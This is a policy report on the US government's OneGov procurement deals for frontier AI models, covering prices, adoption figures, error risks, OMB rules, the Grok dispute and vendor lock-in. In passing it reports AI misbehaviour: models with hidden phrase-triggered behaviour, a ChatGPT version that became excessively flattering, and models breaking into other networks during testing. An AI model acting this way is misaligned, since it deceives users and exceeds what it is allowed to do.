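# AI safety perspectives on the US government's OneGov deals for frontier AI models

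## How the OneGov AI deals work and who has commented on them

The US General Services Administration (GSA), the main purchasing agency for the civilian side of the federal government, launched the OneGov programme in April 2025 to negotiate one price and one set of terms with each technology supplier for all federal agencies. Most OneGov agreements cover ordinary software from companies such as Adobe and Microsoft, but since August 2025 the programme has also offered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all entered the programme at prices of a dollar or less.

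Within nine months, the offers had made AI tools available to more than three million government workers. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could do serious harm, have written little about the offers. Policy groups and scholars of government purchasing have written more. Their concerns range from invented citations in official reports to a government that cannot function without a few companies. Some safety researchers instead think the government is adopting AI too slowly.

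### From the company to the civil servant

A company must first get its product onto the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing list of pre-approved commercial products and suppliers. Agencies buying from the Schedule can use contract terms that GSA has already settled. Negotiating their own would ordinarily take months, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). GSA added ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the list in August 2025, when it said it was looking for models that prioritize truthfulness, accuracy and "freedom from ideological bias".

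OneGov adds a price to the listing. GSA argues in *OneGov IT*, the portal where buyers find the current offers, that agencies used to sign hundreds of separate contracts and often paid different rates for the same product. GSA now negotiates for all agencies at once, directly with the manufacturer. Resellers still handle many of the orders during what GSA calls a transition period. For instance, Anthropic's first offer was available only from the distributor Carahsoft.

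FedRAMP is the federal programme that checks the cybersecurity of cloud services before agencies use them; it does not test whether a model's answers are true. GSA tells agencies in its buyer's guide, *Buy SI*, that every cloud provider must hold a FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting one. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, GSA's current term for AI.) An agency also needs an authority to operate, which is formal permission to run the system, and GSA advises it to build on one that another agency has already issued.

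The words "in the process" are broad, and the products were at different stages of authorisation. Google's cloud products and Claude for Government were already authorised at FedRAMP High, the level for the most sensitive unclassified work, when their deals began. Claude Enterprise, which agencies could order from August 2025, was still working towards the lower Moderate level in October 2026. When GSA announced the Grok agreement, it promised agencies only an "upgrade path" to subscriptions in line with FedRAMP.

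After the agency places its order, staff can log in to the supplier's own product or use USAi, GSA's platform for testing and using models from several companies. USAi was free when GSA launched it in August 2025, but since September 2026 agencies have paid a platform fee plus the cost of whatever they use. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (Bracken, 2026) quotes Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, who argues that GSA does the "boring" work of buying and testing, which saves agencies months of authorisation and several small pilots that all solve the same problem.

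### Prices and renewals

In the first round of deals, AI companies charged a nominal sum for a limited period. In the second round, which began in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic moved to consumption-based pricing, charging by the number of tokens (short fragments of words) a model processes.

| Supplier | Announced | Price | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | $1 per agency | One year at first; ended 30 September 2026 |
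| Anthropic | August 2025 | $1 per agency, later listed as per user | Up to one year at first; ended 31 October 2026 |
| Google | August 2025 | $0.47 per agency | Now runs to 28 February 2027 |
| xAI | September 2025 | $0.42 per organisation | 18 months, to March 2027 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | 50% off tokens | 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | 40% off tokens | To January 2029 |

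OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise. According to GSA (2025), the deal also included training and a further 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models.

Sources disagree about whether Anthropic's $1 price was per agency or per user. GSA announced "Access for $1 Per Agency" in August 2025, for all three branches of government, and *GSA OneGov Initiative*, the offer sheet from the reseller Carahsoft, also gives the price per organisation. The original price was therefore almost certainly per agency. By August 2026, GSA's portal listed the same deal at "$1 per User", and *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) used the same wording. GSA and Anthropic may have changed the price when they moved the end date from 10 August to 30 September, or the listing may be wrong. The difference in cost is small, since even a department with 100,000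 users would have owed only $100,000. The disagreement over which models were included matters more. GSA promised agencies Anthropic's frontier models with continuous updates, while Carahsoft limited the offer to Haiku and Sonnet, the smaller models in Anthropic's range at the time.

Claude was also out of the programme for about a month. GSA removed it from USAi and the Schedule on 27 February 2026, under a presidential order to stop using Anthropic's technology, and restored it after a court suspended the order on 26 March.

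Google has kept its token price. GSA (2025) described the Gemini offer as valid through 2026, but the portal later gave its end date as 30 September 2026, and a first extension moved that to Sunday 15 November, when the offer lapsed. Two days later, GSA's website showed a new end date of 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Google declined to comment and GSA did not immediately respond, so nobody has said publicly whether Google is negotiating a token discount like the other two.

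OpenAI's second deal has no minimum order and no platform fee. Will (2026) reports in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that the company is also waiving a monthly charge of $15 per user. State, local and tribal governments can now buy on the same terms, which OpenAI says opens the offer to about 23 million people. Anthropic's new terms are similar and cover its enterprise and government products as well as its API, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software. Both deals replace a trivial flat fee with a bill that grows with use. Wilkinson (2026) noted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the new bills are hard to predict.

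### Access and actual use

The large user figures cited for the OneGov AI deals measure access. In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, told a conference that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offerings, making the technology available to about 3.4 million people across government. GovExec's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026), a Nextgov/FCW story, reported her remark. Buyers included the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State. By September GSA had raised the figure to roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

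Usage figures are scarcer and much smaller. Only several thousand federal employees had tried USAi by May 2026, nine months after its launch. OpenAI cites more than a million people, but that number includes state and local government, and sources differ on what it counts. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (August 2026) described them as users, while Will reported the following month that they were government employees who "already have access". Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) put weekly users of Claude for Government at about eight times their February level, and usage across civilian agencies at about 20 times that of a year earlier. About 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude. Without a starting number, the number of civil servants using it can't be calculated from the growth rates.

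The Pentagon offers the clearest comparison, though its figure is not from OneGov. Its chief technology officer said in June 2026 that 1.5 million personnel were using commercial AI tools, up from 80,000 in December 2025. Fortune (2026) calculated that this was 43% of a staff of about 3.5 million. Civilian agencies probably have not come much closer to universal use, but no published count confirms this.

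Use is also very uneven between agencies. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, analyzes the inventories in which agencies list their applications of AI. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 use cases, 69% more than the year before. Large agencies, those with over 15,000 employees, accounted for 76% of these, an average of 211 each, and their share has been growing. The 11 small agencies that reported any use cases had 60 in total, or 2%, an average of five each. Agencies compile the inventories themselves, not always consistently, and count applications rather than users, so a chatbot for a whole department could be a single entry. Nearly 60% of the entries with a known status were still pilots or had not yet reached deployment.

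Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 use cases as high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. The category comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind agencies on how they buy and use AI. Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in operation lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

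### The government's case

The White House set out the policy behind the deals in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, which Quartz quoted as instructing agencies to give access and training to "all employees whose work could benefit from access to frontier language models". Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 had already told agencies to cut bureaucratic delay in adopting AI. A one-dollar price and a ready-made contract are an obvious way to carry out that instruction quickly.

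GSA's main argument for the deals is that they save money. In its September 2026 announcement of the new OpenAI deal, GSA said OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion in total, including about $1.4 billion from the AI agreements. It did not explain how it calculated these figures. The AI savings come to about $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access, whether or not they used the tools. If GSA measured the savings against list prices, much of that sum is money agencies would never have spent. Still, the discounts are real, and a single negotiator has an advantage over dozens of agencies bargaining separately.

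Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, said agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", and the first deals let them do that. She called paying by consumption "the next logical step". This seems reasonable for a technology that changes faster than a federal budget cycle, which starts a year and a half before the money is available. With four suppliers on offer, an agency can also compare products before choosing one. GSA acknowledges reduced competition as one of the concerns about OneGov, and says it is phasing the programme in to address these concerns.

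Evidence on productivity is thinner, and much of it comes from the states. Pennsylvania state employees in a ChatGPT pilot saved about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks, a result that Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1* cited in favour of the federal deal. In a four-week pilot in Utah, 34 developers across ten state agencies got Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and 71% of them reported saving 20 hours or more. Anthropic's best federal example is a security team that used the company's Claude Mythos model to find and patch a flaw in a critical system in about two days, after a human test the month before had missed it. Anthropic picked the Utah and federal cases to promote its product, and reported time savings don't show that the work improved.

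GSA is more careful in its advice to buyers than in its press releases. It advises agencies to define the problem before choosing a tool, to start with a small group of users and measure the results, and to limit usage because costs can grow quickly. An agency that followed this advice would take some time to give all its staff access.

### Who has commented

Few of the commentators are technical AI safety researchers, and many were not writing about OneGov at all. Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, dates from April 2025, four months before the first AI deal, and discusses government adoption in general. Vaintrob wants adoption to go faster but warns that haste could backfire. Writers on LessWrong, an online forum central to the AI safety community, have also mostly discussed the government's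 use of language models in general. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group focused on AI risk, approaches federal purchasing as an advocate. Consumer and civil-liberties groups have concentrated on harm to the public, and some of them wrote letters urging the government to drop Grok. An August 2025 critique in Tech Policy Press, an outlet on technology and democracy, addresses the $1 deals directly and concludes that the harms of large-scale deployment outweigh GSA's ambitions. Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, also addresses the deals directly in a March 2026 paper on the promotional prices. She is concerned that the low prices will weaken agencies' bargaining power.

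## Errors in official work and who answers for them

Much of the worry about the rollout is that a model's false statements will end up in official decisions. Current models still hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact, for instance by citing a study that does not exist. Such a mistake wastes a few minutes in a private draft, but in a benefits letter or a health report it can cost someone money or mislead the public, and it may be unclear who should have caught it.

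### From the prompt to the appeal

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, an official who handles disability claims uploads a claimant's file, including some scanned forms, and asks a chatbot to summarise it and draft a decision letter. The most important rules for this case come from OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21.

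An official can make a mistake in the prompt, such as leaving out a page or asking for a refusal letter before anyone has decided to refuse. The official is responsible for these mistakes, though the agency shares the blame if it never trained its staff to use the tool.

Even with a sound prompt, a model may misread a date on a scanned form and write that the claimant missed a deadline. M-25-21 binds only agencies, so any liability the company that made the model has for the error must come from its contract or other law.

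A supervisor then reviews the letter. It is well written and matches the summary, because the same model wrote both. To find the mistake, the supervisor would have to open the original form, which the chatbot was meant to make unnecessary. This review is probably the weakest step in the process. The supervisor is responsible for it, but senior managers decide how many letters one person has to check in a day.

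Once the supervisor signs the letter, it is the agency's decision, whatever software drafted it, and the claimant's payments stop. For the most consequential uses of AI, OMB's memo M-25-21 requires agencies to offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", which they can do through their existing appeals process. But none of the memo's minimum practices requires the agency to tell the claimant that AI was involved, so the claimant may argue about medical evidence when the real problem is a misread date. OMB also states that the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably couldn't sue over a breach of it and would have to rely on ordinary administrative law.

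### How often models get things wrong

The best models now make few mistakes on simple questions, but they still make some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote the questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get every question in a group right on repeated tries.

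Scores on the stricter measure ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. An agency that pays by the token has a reason to pick a cheaper model, but it could get much less consistent results.

These figures probably overstate how often a good model gets an ordinary office question wrong, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts. However, their questions are shorter than many official tasks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text, which is a problem for agencies that work from scanned forms.

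Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on longer tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers judged the results as they would a colleague's. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including newer ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in a month, so these scores may soon be out of date. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model check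 its own drafts.

Results from the Center for AI Safety are lower still. In its paper *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges rated the work of Claude Fable 5, an older model, at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects, up from 2.5% for the best model when the Center first released the test. But many of the projects were in fields like animation and architecture, which have little to do with drafting letters. None of these groups tested models on government documents.

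A rough calculation shows why even a low error rate could matter. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the federal government. Suppose 500,000 staff, about a seventh of those with access, each ask a model five questions a day, and the model gets 2% of them wrong. It would then give 50,000 wrong answers a day out of 2.5 million. Human review would leave 5,000 of those errors in place if it caught 90% of them, and 25,000 if it caught half.

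Most of the surviving errors would be harmless, such as a wrong detail in a meeting summary. The calculation also doesn't subtract the mistakes that staff would have made without AI, as a fair comparison would. Still, the result depends heavily on how well people review the output, and there is little evidence on that. Agencies that share a model could also repeat the same mistake.

### Mistakes in federal work so far

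The best-known cases either predate OneGov's AI deals or involve other tools. In May 2025 the White House's Make America Healthy Again commission published a report on children's health, and the news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The Washington Post then found that some references contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and the health department corrected the report, but neither said whether anyone had used AI. Several people must have read the report before it came out, yet it was journalists who found the errors. OneGov offered no AI models until three months later, so it can't have supplied any AI tool used.

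The Food and Drug Administration launched a chatbot called Elsa in June 2025, before the first OneGov deal for a frontier model. The following month, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that it could hallucinate, and staff did not have to use it. Elsa reportedly runs on Claude, a family of models that later became available through OneGov. No drug decision is known to have relied on an invented study.

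The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) warned in January 2026 that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from the chat tools its clinicians were using. Those tools were the department's own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, neither of which belongs to the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok offers. No particular mistake has come to light, but that doesn't tell us much if hospitals have no system for recording AI errors.

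### What agencies check before use

FedRAMP, the cybersecurity programme for cloud services, covers areas such as access controls, network weaknesses and monitoring, and an agency's own IT department mostly checks the same areas. These checks are useful because officials put sensitive data into the tools. But a model can pass all of them and still invent a citation, steer users towards certain conclusions, or have hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. Researchers still lack a dependable test for such hidden behaviour.

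The testing GSA promises on USAi might fill this gap, but in the remarks Bracken reported, Ryan Palmer did not explain what GSA tests for or what would make a model fail. It is also unclear whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's body for evaluating AI models, tests the OneGov models before agencies get them.

Even a good central test would not show that a model is reliable for every task, because a model that summarises emails well may still misread claim forms. Someone has to test the model for its particular use, and M-25-21 gives that job to the agency.

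### The duties for high-impact AI

M-25-21 replaced a memo from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The strict duties apply only to high-impact AI. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. These uses include diagnosing patients, assessing the risk posed by a criminal suspect, and deciding whether someone can keep receiving benefits.

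An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before deploying it. If the agency can't inspect the underlying model, as is normal with ChatGPT or Claude, it can test the service by submitting questions and studying the answers. A colleague who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and maintain suitable human oversight. It must also offer human review and appeals, and take feedback from users and the public.

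Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. But small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, which matters because many federal AI projects are still pilots. The same officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The memo does not cover national security systems.

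For OneGov tools, the biggest gap is probably in the definition of high-impact AI. In the disability case, the agency could argue that the supervisor made the decision and the chatbot only helped with drafting. OMB partly anticipates this argument, since a use can be high-impact even when a human oversees it. But OMB also accepts that AI can play a part in a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome, and the agency judges this for its own uses. A general chatbot on everyone's computer is especially hard to classify because staff might use it to write both meeting notes and benefits letters.

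The duty to stop has had some effect, but agencies' responses to the deadline were mixed. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems and withdrew four others from deployment, three months after its inspector general's warning.

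The Department of Energy had listed two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, then reclassified them, which exempted them from the requirements for high-impact uses. The change may well have been correct, since Copilot is mostly an office assistant, but it shows that an agency's own classification determines whether the requirements apply. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

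GSA published an inventory that did not sort its AI uses by risk. The departments of Health and Human Services and Transportation, which had both bought AI through OneGov, had posted no update and did not respond to questions. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024 and found it "pretty concerning" that some were still struggling to report progress.

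### Grok as the test case

The most sustained attempt to use M-25-21 against a OneGov model concerns Grok. In August 2025, a month before GSA announced its deal with xAI, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2025) and about 30 other organisations wrote to OMB asking it to bar Grok from federal use. They cited news reports that Grok had promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, expressed doubt about the Holocaust death toll and called itself "MechaHitler". They also complained that xAI had published no safety testing, an omission that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had called "reckless" and "completely irresponsible". Those researchers work for xAI's competitors, but publishing such tests was by then standard in the industry.

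Nearly all of this evidence concerns the public version of Grok, especially its posts on X. The letter contains no example of a federal employee getting a harmful answer, and the government version could behave differently. But without published tests, outsiders had little other evidence.

The coalition's position also went beyond Grok. Public Citizen argued that until Congress passes strong legislation, "no LLM, including Grok, should be trusted for use by the federal government." ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are also LLMs (large language models), so on that view the government would have to stop using them too, and Grok's particular record hardly matters. The coalition's later letters ask only for action on Grok, which is a much easier request to defend.

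Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), sent in October after the $0.42 deal, added testimony from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. When Senator Jacky Rosen confronted him with examples of Grok's antisemitic output, he replied that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". The president's executive order on AI procurement requires models to be both. The coalition called his reply an official acknowledgment that Grok's outputs broke the rules. That is a fair reading of what he said about the examples, but he did not say that Grok as a product failed the standard. When Senator Ed Markey raised Grok's political leanings, Kratsios said only that a model would violate the order if it wasn't truth-seeking or accurate.

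The evidence was more serious by the time of Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), sent in February. Users had got Grok to produce sexualised images of children, and of women without their consent. On one day in December, it reportedly produced about one nonconsensual image a minute. The coalition demanded that OMB suspend Grok, investigate how it had got through procurement, and disclose any safety tests.

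All three letters rely on the duty in M-25-21 to stop using AI when an agency can't properly reduce the risk. This duty supports their case less than the coalition suggests, because it applies to high-impact uses. An agency that used Grok to help decide benefit claims would have to meet it, but GSA does not breach it merely by offering Grok for sale. Public Citizen also claimed that the memo required GSA to publish an assessment of Grok. OMB instead requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact. Neither follow-up letter mentions a reply from OMB.

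A better argument for suspension doesn't depend on a breach. In *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, on a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen treats a pause as ordinary risk management. Branch argues that agencies should reconsider a product when new evidence changes the risk, and that they can do this without concluding that the supplier broke the law. xAI said it had added safeguards, but independent tests still found sexualised output on Grok's website and app.

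Branch also argues that it is fair to single out Grok even though every language model has flaws, because other models' problems don't excuse Grok's. Buyers do have to compare products, but the comparison supports Branch's case. Agencies could already get three other frontier models through OneGov for a dollar or less, so pausing Grok while someone tested it would have caused most of them little disruption.

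## Reliance on a few companies and the case for adopting early

An agency can drop one supplier's model fairly easily while it has alternatives and its staff have not built their work around that model. Critics of the OneGov deals expect switching to get harder as people get used to the tools. Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought argues, by contrast, that a government slow to adopt AI will end up with even less control over the companies that make it.

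### From free trial to renewal

A department might accept a $1 offer and at first use the chatbot to tidy up emails, when few of its staff would miss it. Six months later, they have saved the prompts that work, uploaded the documents they use most and written the chatbot into their instructions for new colleagues. The department has let the contract for an older product lapse, and nobody is testing alternatives because the chatbot costs almost nothing. When the offer ends, the department can still leave, but it would have to retrain its staff and rebuild their saved work. It will probably pay any price it finds less painful than switching.

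Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, calls this behavioural lock-in, as distinct from the more familiar technical kind, such as when a customer can't move its data to another system. At an August 2026 webinar covered by FedScoop, she said she "would weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. In her paper on the promotional prices, she argues that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal", so they should secure good terms and prepare to walk away while the tools are still cheap. But if an agency takes a tool away, staff may turn to one that nobody approved. In a Thomson Reuters study, 27% of government professionals reported already using unsanctioned AI tools.

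The supplier also learns how much each agency relies on it. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected companies to base renewal prices on usage during the trial. He welcomed this as transparent pricing, but a supplier could use the same data to identify which customers would struggle to leave.

So far, the renewal terms have been more favorable to agencies than Tillipman's argument might suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept large discounts and asked for no minimum purchase, so an agency that stops using their models stops paying. GSA's joint negotiation may have helped. But the next negotiation could be harder, because some agencies will have had more than three years to form habits by the time these deals end.

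### What the bills could look like

Suppose a department has 10,000 staff who each use 50,000 tokens a day, counting what the model reads and what it writes. Over 250 working days, that comes to 125 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the department would owe $625,000 a year, or $312,500 after a 50% discount. The discounted total is about $31 per person, which most departments could easily afford.

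AI agents could change this. They carry out tasks over many steps and may reread files and their own earlier work at each one, so they can use far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. If agents raised the department's usage twentyfold, the discounted bill would be $6.25 million, and it would double if the discount lapsed. Actual bills will depend on which models staff choose, and suppliers usually charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads.

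Other charges could matter too. OpenAI is waiving a monthly fee of $15 per user. For 10,000 staff, that fee would come to $1.8 million a year, nearly six times the discounted chatbot bill.

Anthropic seems to expect heavy use, since it estimates that its new 40% discount will save the government $1 billion. If that figure compares the discounted price with the list price, the government would be spending about $1.5 billion on Claude. Anthropic does not explain the estimate, which may be optimistic, but the purchase would still be far larger than a $1 trial.

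These bills are hard to predict partly because suppliers are not open about how they count and bill tokens, according to the analyst firm Gartner, which Wilkinson cites. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another analyst firm, warns that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost.

### The Ask Sage protest

Ask Sage, a competitor that sells a generative AI platform to government, objected to the pricing within ten days of the first deal. On 15 August 2025, it filed protests against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts. Nicolas Chaillan, Ask Sage's chief executive and a former chief software officer of the Air Force, said there was "no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". In Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, he also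 argued that the products lacked the required security authorisations and that the prices broke a rule requiring the government to pay commercial prices for commercial products. Ask Sage later filed a third protest, against the Google deal.

Ask Sage stood to lose business from the deals, since an agency with ChatGPT for $1 has less reason to pay for a rival platform. But Chaillan was right that agencies were signing up without knowing what the second year would cost.

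GAO never decided whether the offers would lock agencies in. According to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), GSA had added ChatGPT to an existing contract with the reseller Carahsoft in 2024, and it created the $1 offer by changing that contract's price list. GAO does not normally review changes to existing contracts unless they go beyond the original scope, and only an actual or prospective bidder can bring such a case. Ask Sage sells its own product through Carahsoft, so GAO treated it as a supplier rather than a bidder. GAO dismissed its protest over ChatGPT on 18 December, along with the protest over Claude.

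This makes such a deal hard to challenge at GAO. Companies that sell through the reseller have no standing, and the reseller has little reason to protest a change to its own contract.

### A few companies behind many agencies

Nina-Simone Edwards of Georgetown Law's Institute of Technology Law and Policy, who wrote the August 2025 critique of the $1 deals in Tech Policy Press, worries more about control than price. If many agencies work through OpenAI and Anthropic, the government must rely on those companies when something breaks, and one successful attack on either could expose sensitive data. Even without a leak, a company might keep the data, reuse it or have to hand it over under a subpoena. With Google and xAI also in the programme, the government depends less on any one company, but more companies may hold its data.

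Edwards also argues that the Privacy Act and freedom of information law do not hold private companies to the same standards as agencies. This is somewhat too strong, because the Privacy Act covers contractors that run a system of personal records for an agency. It is less clear when a general chatbot would count as such a system.

Having several suppliers may also protect agencies less than it seems to. *AI in Government* (prue, 2025), a LessWrong post published two months before the first deal, argues that the leading models have similar designs, learn from overlapping data and are tuned in similar ways, so a flaw could show up in all of them at once. In an example prue calls "somewhat absurd", several governments' models all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war, and officials trust the advice because the models all agree. In a civilian version, the models at several benefits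 agencies might all misread the same form.

The post's two real cases each involved one company's model, so they are better evidence for keeping several suppliers than for the claim that all models fail together. In one, a version of ChatGPT became excessively flattering. In the other, Grok brought up "white genocide" when users had asked about something else.

As a precedent, prue cites the Pentagon's old rule that at least two factories must be able to make critical military chips. The post recommends a similar mix of AI suppliers and hardware, and suggests comparing several models' answers before important decisions. OneGov makes this possible by offering four companies' models, but an agency can still choose to buy from only one.

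Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to Pentagon contracts outside OneGov that relied on AI companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. In remarks to The Intercept that the AI Now Institute republished, she called this a conflict of interest and asked for independent assessments instead. She also questioned whether the companies were fit for the job, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

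The Pentagon has good reason to ask the companies, because they see new capabilities before anyone else, but it risks having nobody who can check their answers.

### The case for adopting early

Vaintrob argued that the government was behind the private sector in adopting AI. In 2025, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Defense Department held 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies especially far behind. Vaintrob expected the gap to grow, because organisations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use the next models. If AI progress speeds up, even a constant delay of two years would leave the government further behind each year.

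A government in that position would struggle to oversee AI companies. Their systems might take important actions faster than regulators could follow, and officials without technical staff could not judge the companies' claims. In practice, the companies would regulate themselves. Power could also shift within the government, towards whichever agencies had learned to use AI.

If agencies wait, Vaintrob expects pressure to automate to build until a crisis or a change of priorities makes them adopt AI all at once, with little time for testing. By then the models would be more capable, and so more dangerous to deploy carelessly. Fewer companies might also be selling them, which would weaken the government's bargaining position. An agency that starts early can learn from the mistakes it makes with weaker models.

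Forethought published this as an argument for careful adoption, and Vaintrob concedes several risks. Whoever controls the government's AI systems could use them to reach sensitive data or quietly influence decisions. The government's reliance on AI companies could weaken its oversight of them, a worry similar to Edwards's. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Steady adoption could also make officials too comfortable with AI and too keen to automate.

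Critics of the essay think it underrates the risk that officials who depend on AI won't want to restrict it, because doing so would make their own work harder. The critics also doubt that a lack of competence is what holds back AI regulation. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that one of them considers competently written, failed because the governor vetoed it. Vaintrob replies that regulation needs both competence and political will, and that companies would have more influence over a government with no expertise of its own or only one supplier.

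Another objection is that government contracts give AI companies more money to develop dangerous systems. The $1 deals brought in almost no revenue, though the new ones will bring in more. Critics also point out that Vaintrob argues gradual adoption is safer but gives no evidence. That criticism is fair, but an agency seems unlikely to do better by testing its first system during an emergency.

### Gradual adoption or a rush?

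OneGov follows one of Vaintrob's main recommendations, which was to speed up purchasing, standardise contract terms and let agencies reuse security approvals. GSA now offers much of this. Vaintrob also called for safe places to experiment. USAi fits that description, although its new fees may deter the small agencies that most need somewhere to experiment.

The programme does much less to build the government's own expertise. Vaintrob wanted agencies to hire technical staff, pay them competitively and test advanced models themselves. Under the first Claude deal, Anthropic supplied the technical support, which GSA (2025) listed among the deal's main features. Anthropic is now adding a programme to help agencies implement Claude. This help is useful, but an agency that learns about AI mainly from its supplier will find it harder to judge the supplier's claims or switch to another.

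Vaintrob also recommended backup systems, with qualified staff who could step in if an automated system failed. Buying a second chatbot through OneGov provides part of that backup, but it does not ensure that anyone still knows how to do the work without a chatbot.

The speed of the rollout is harder to judge. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its whole workforce Claude in December 2025, a couple of months after doing the same with ChatGPT, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. Access spread quickly across the rest of government too, but use seems to lag well behind. No emergency forced agencies to hand over important decisions, so this is not yet the rush that Vaintrob feared. OneGov has let agencies start early, but they will gain little from this unless they also build the expertise that was supposed to make early adoption safe.

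### The Claude ban as a test

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies already using them. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that GSA and the Treasury, State and HHS departments complied with the order.

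HHS cut off its main Claude service the following Monday and told staff to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead. The FDA's chatbot, Elsa, already offered Gemini alongside Claude, so making Gemini the main model was technically quick and didn't require building a new tool.

In NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, an anonymous FDA employee said that there was "no substitute" for Claude in serious scientific work, and that the ban would waste 18 months of effort, including a year of training reviewers to write prompts. This is one person's opinion, and nobody has published a comparison of the agency's work before and after the switch, but it is a good example of what Tillipman calls behavioural lock-in.

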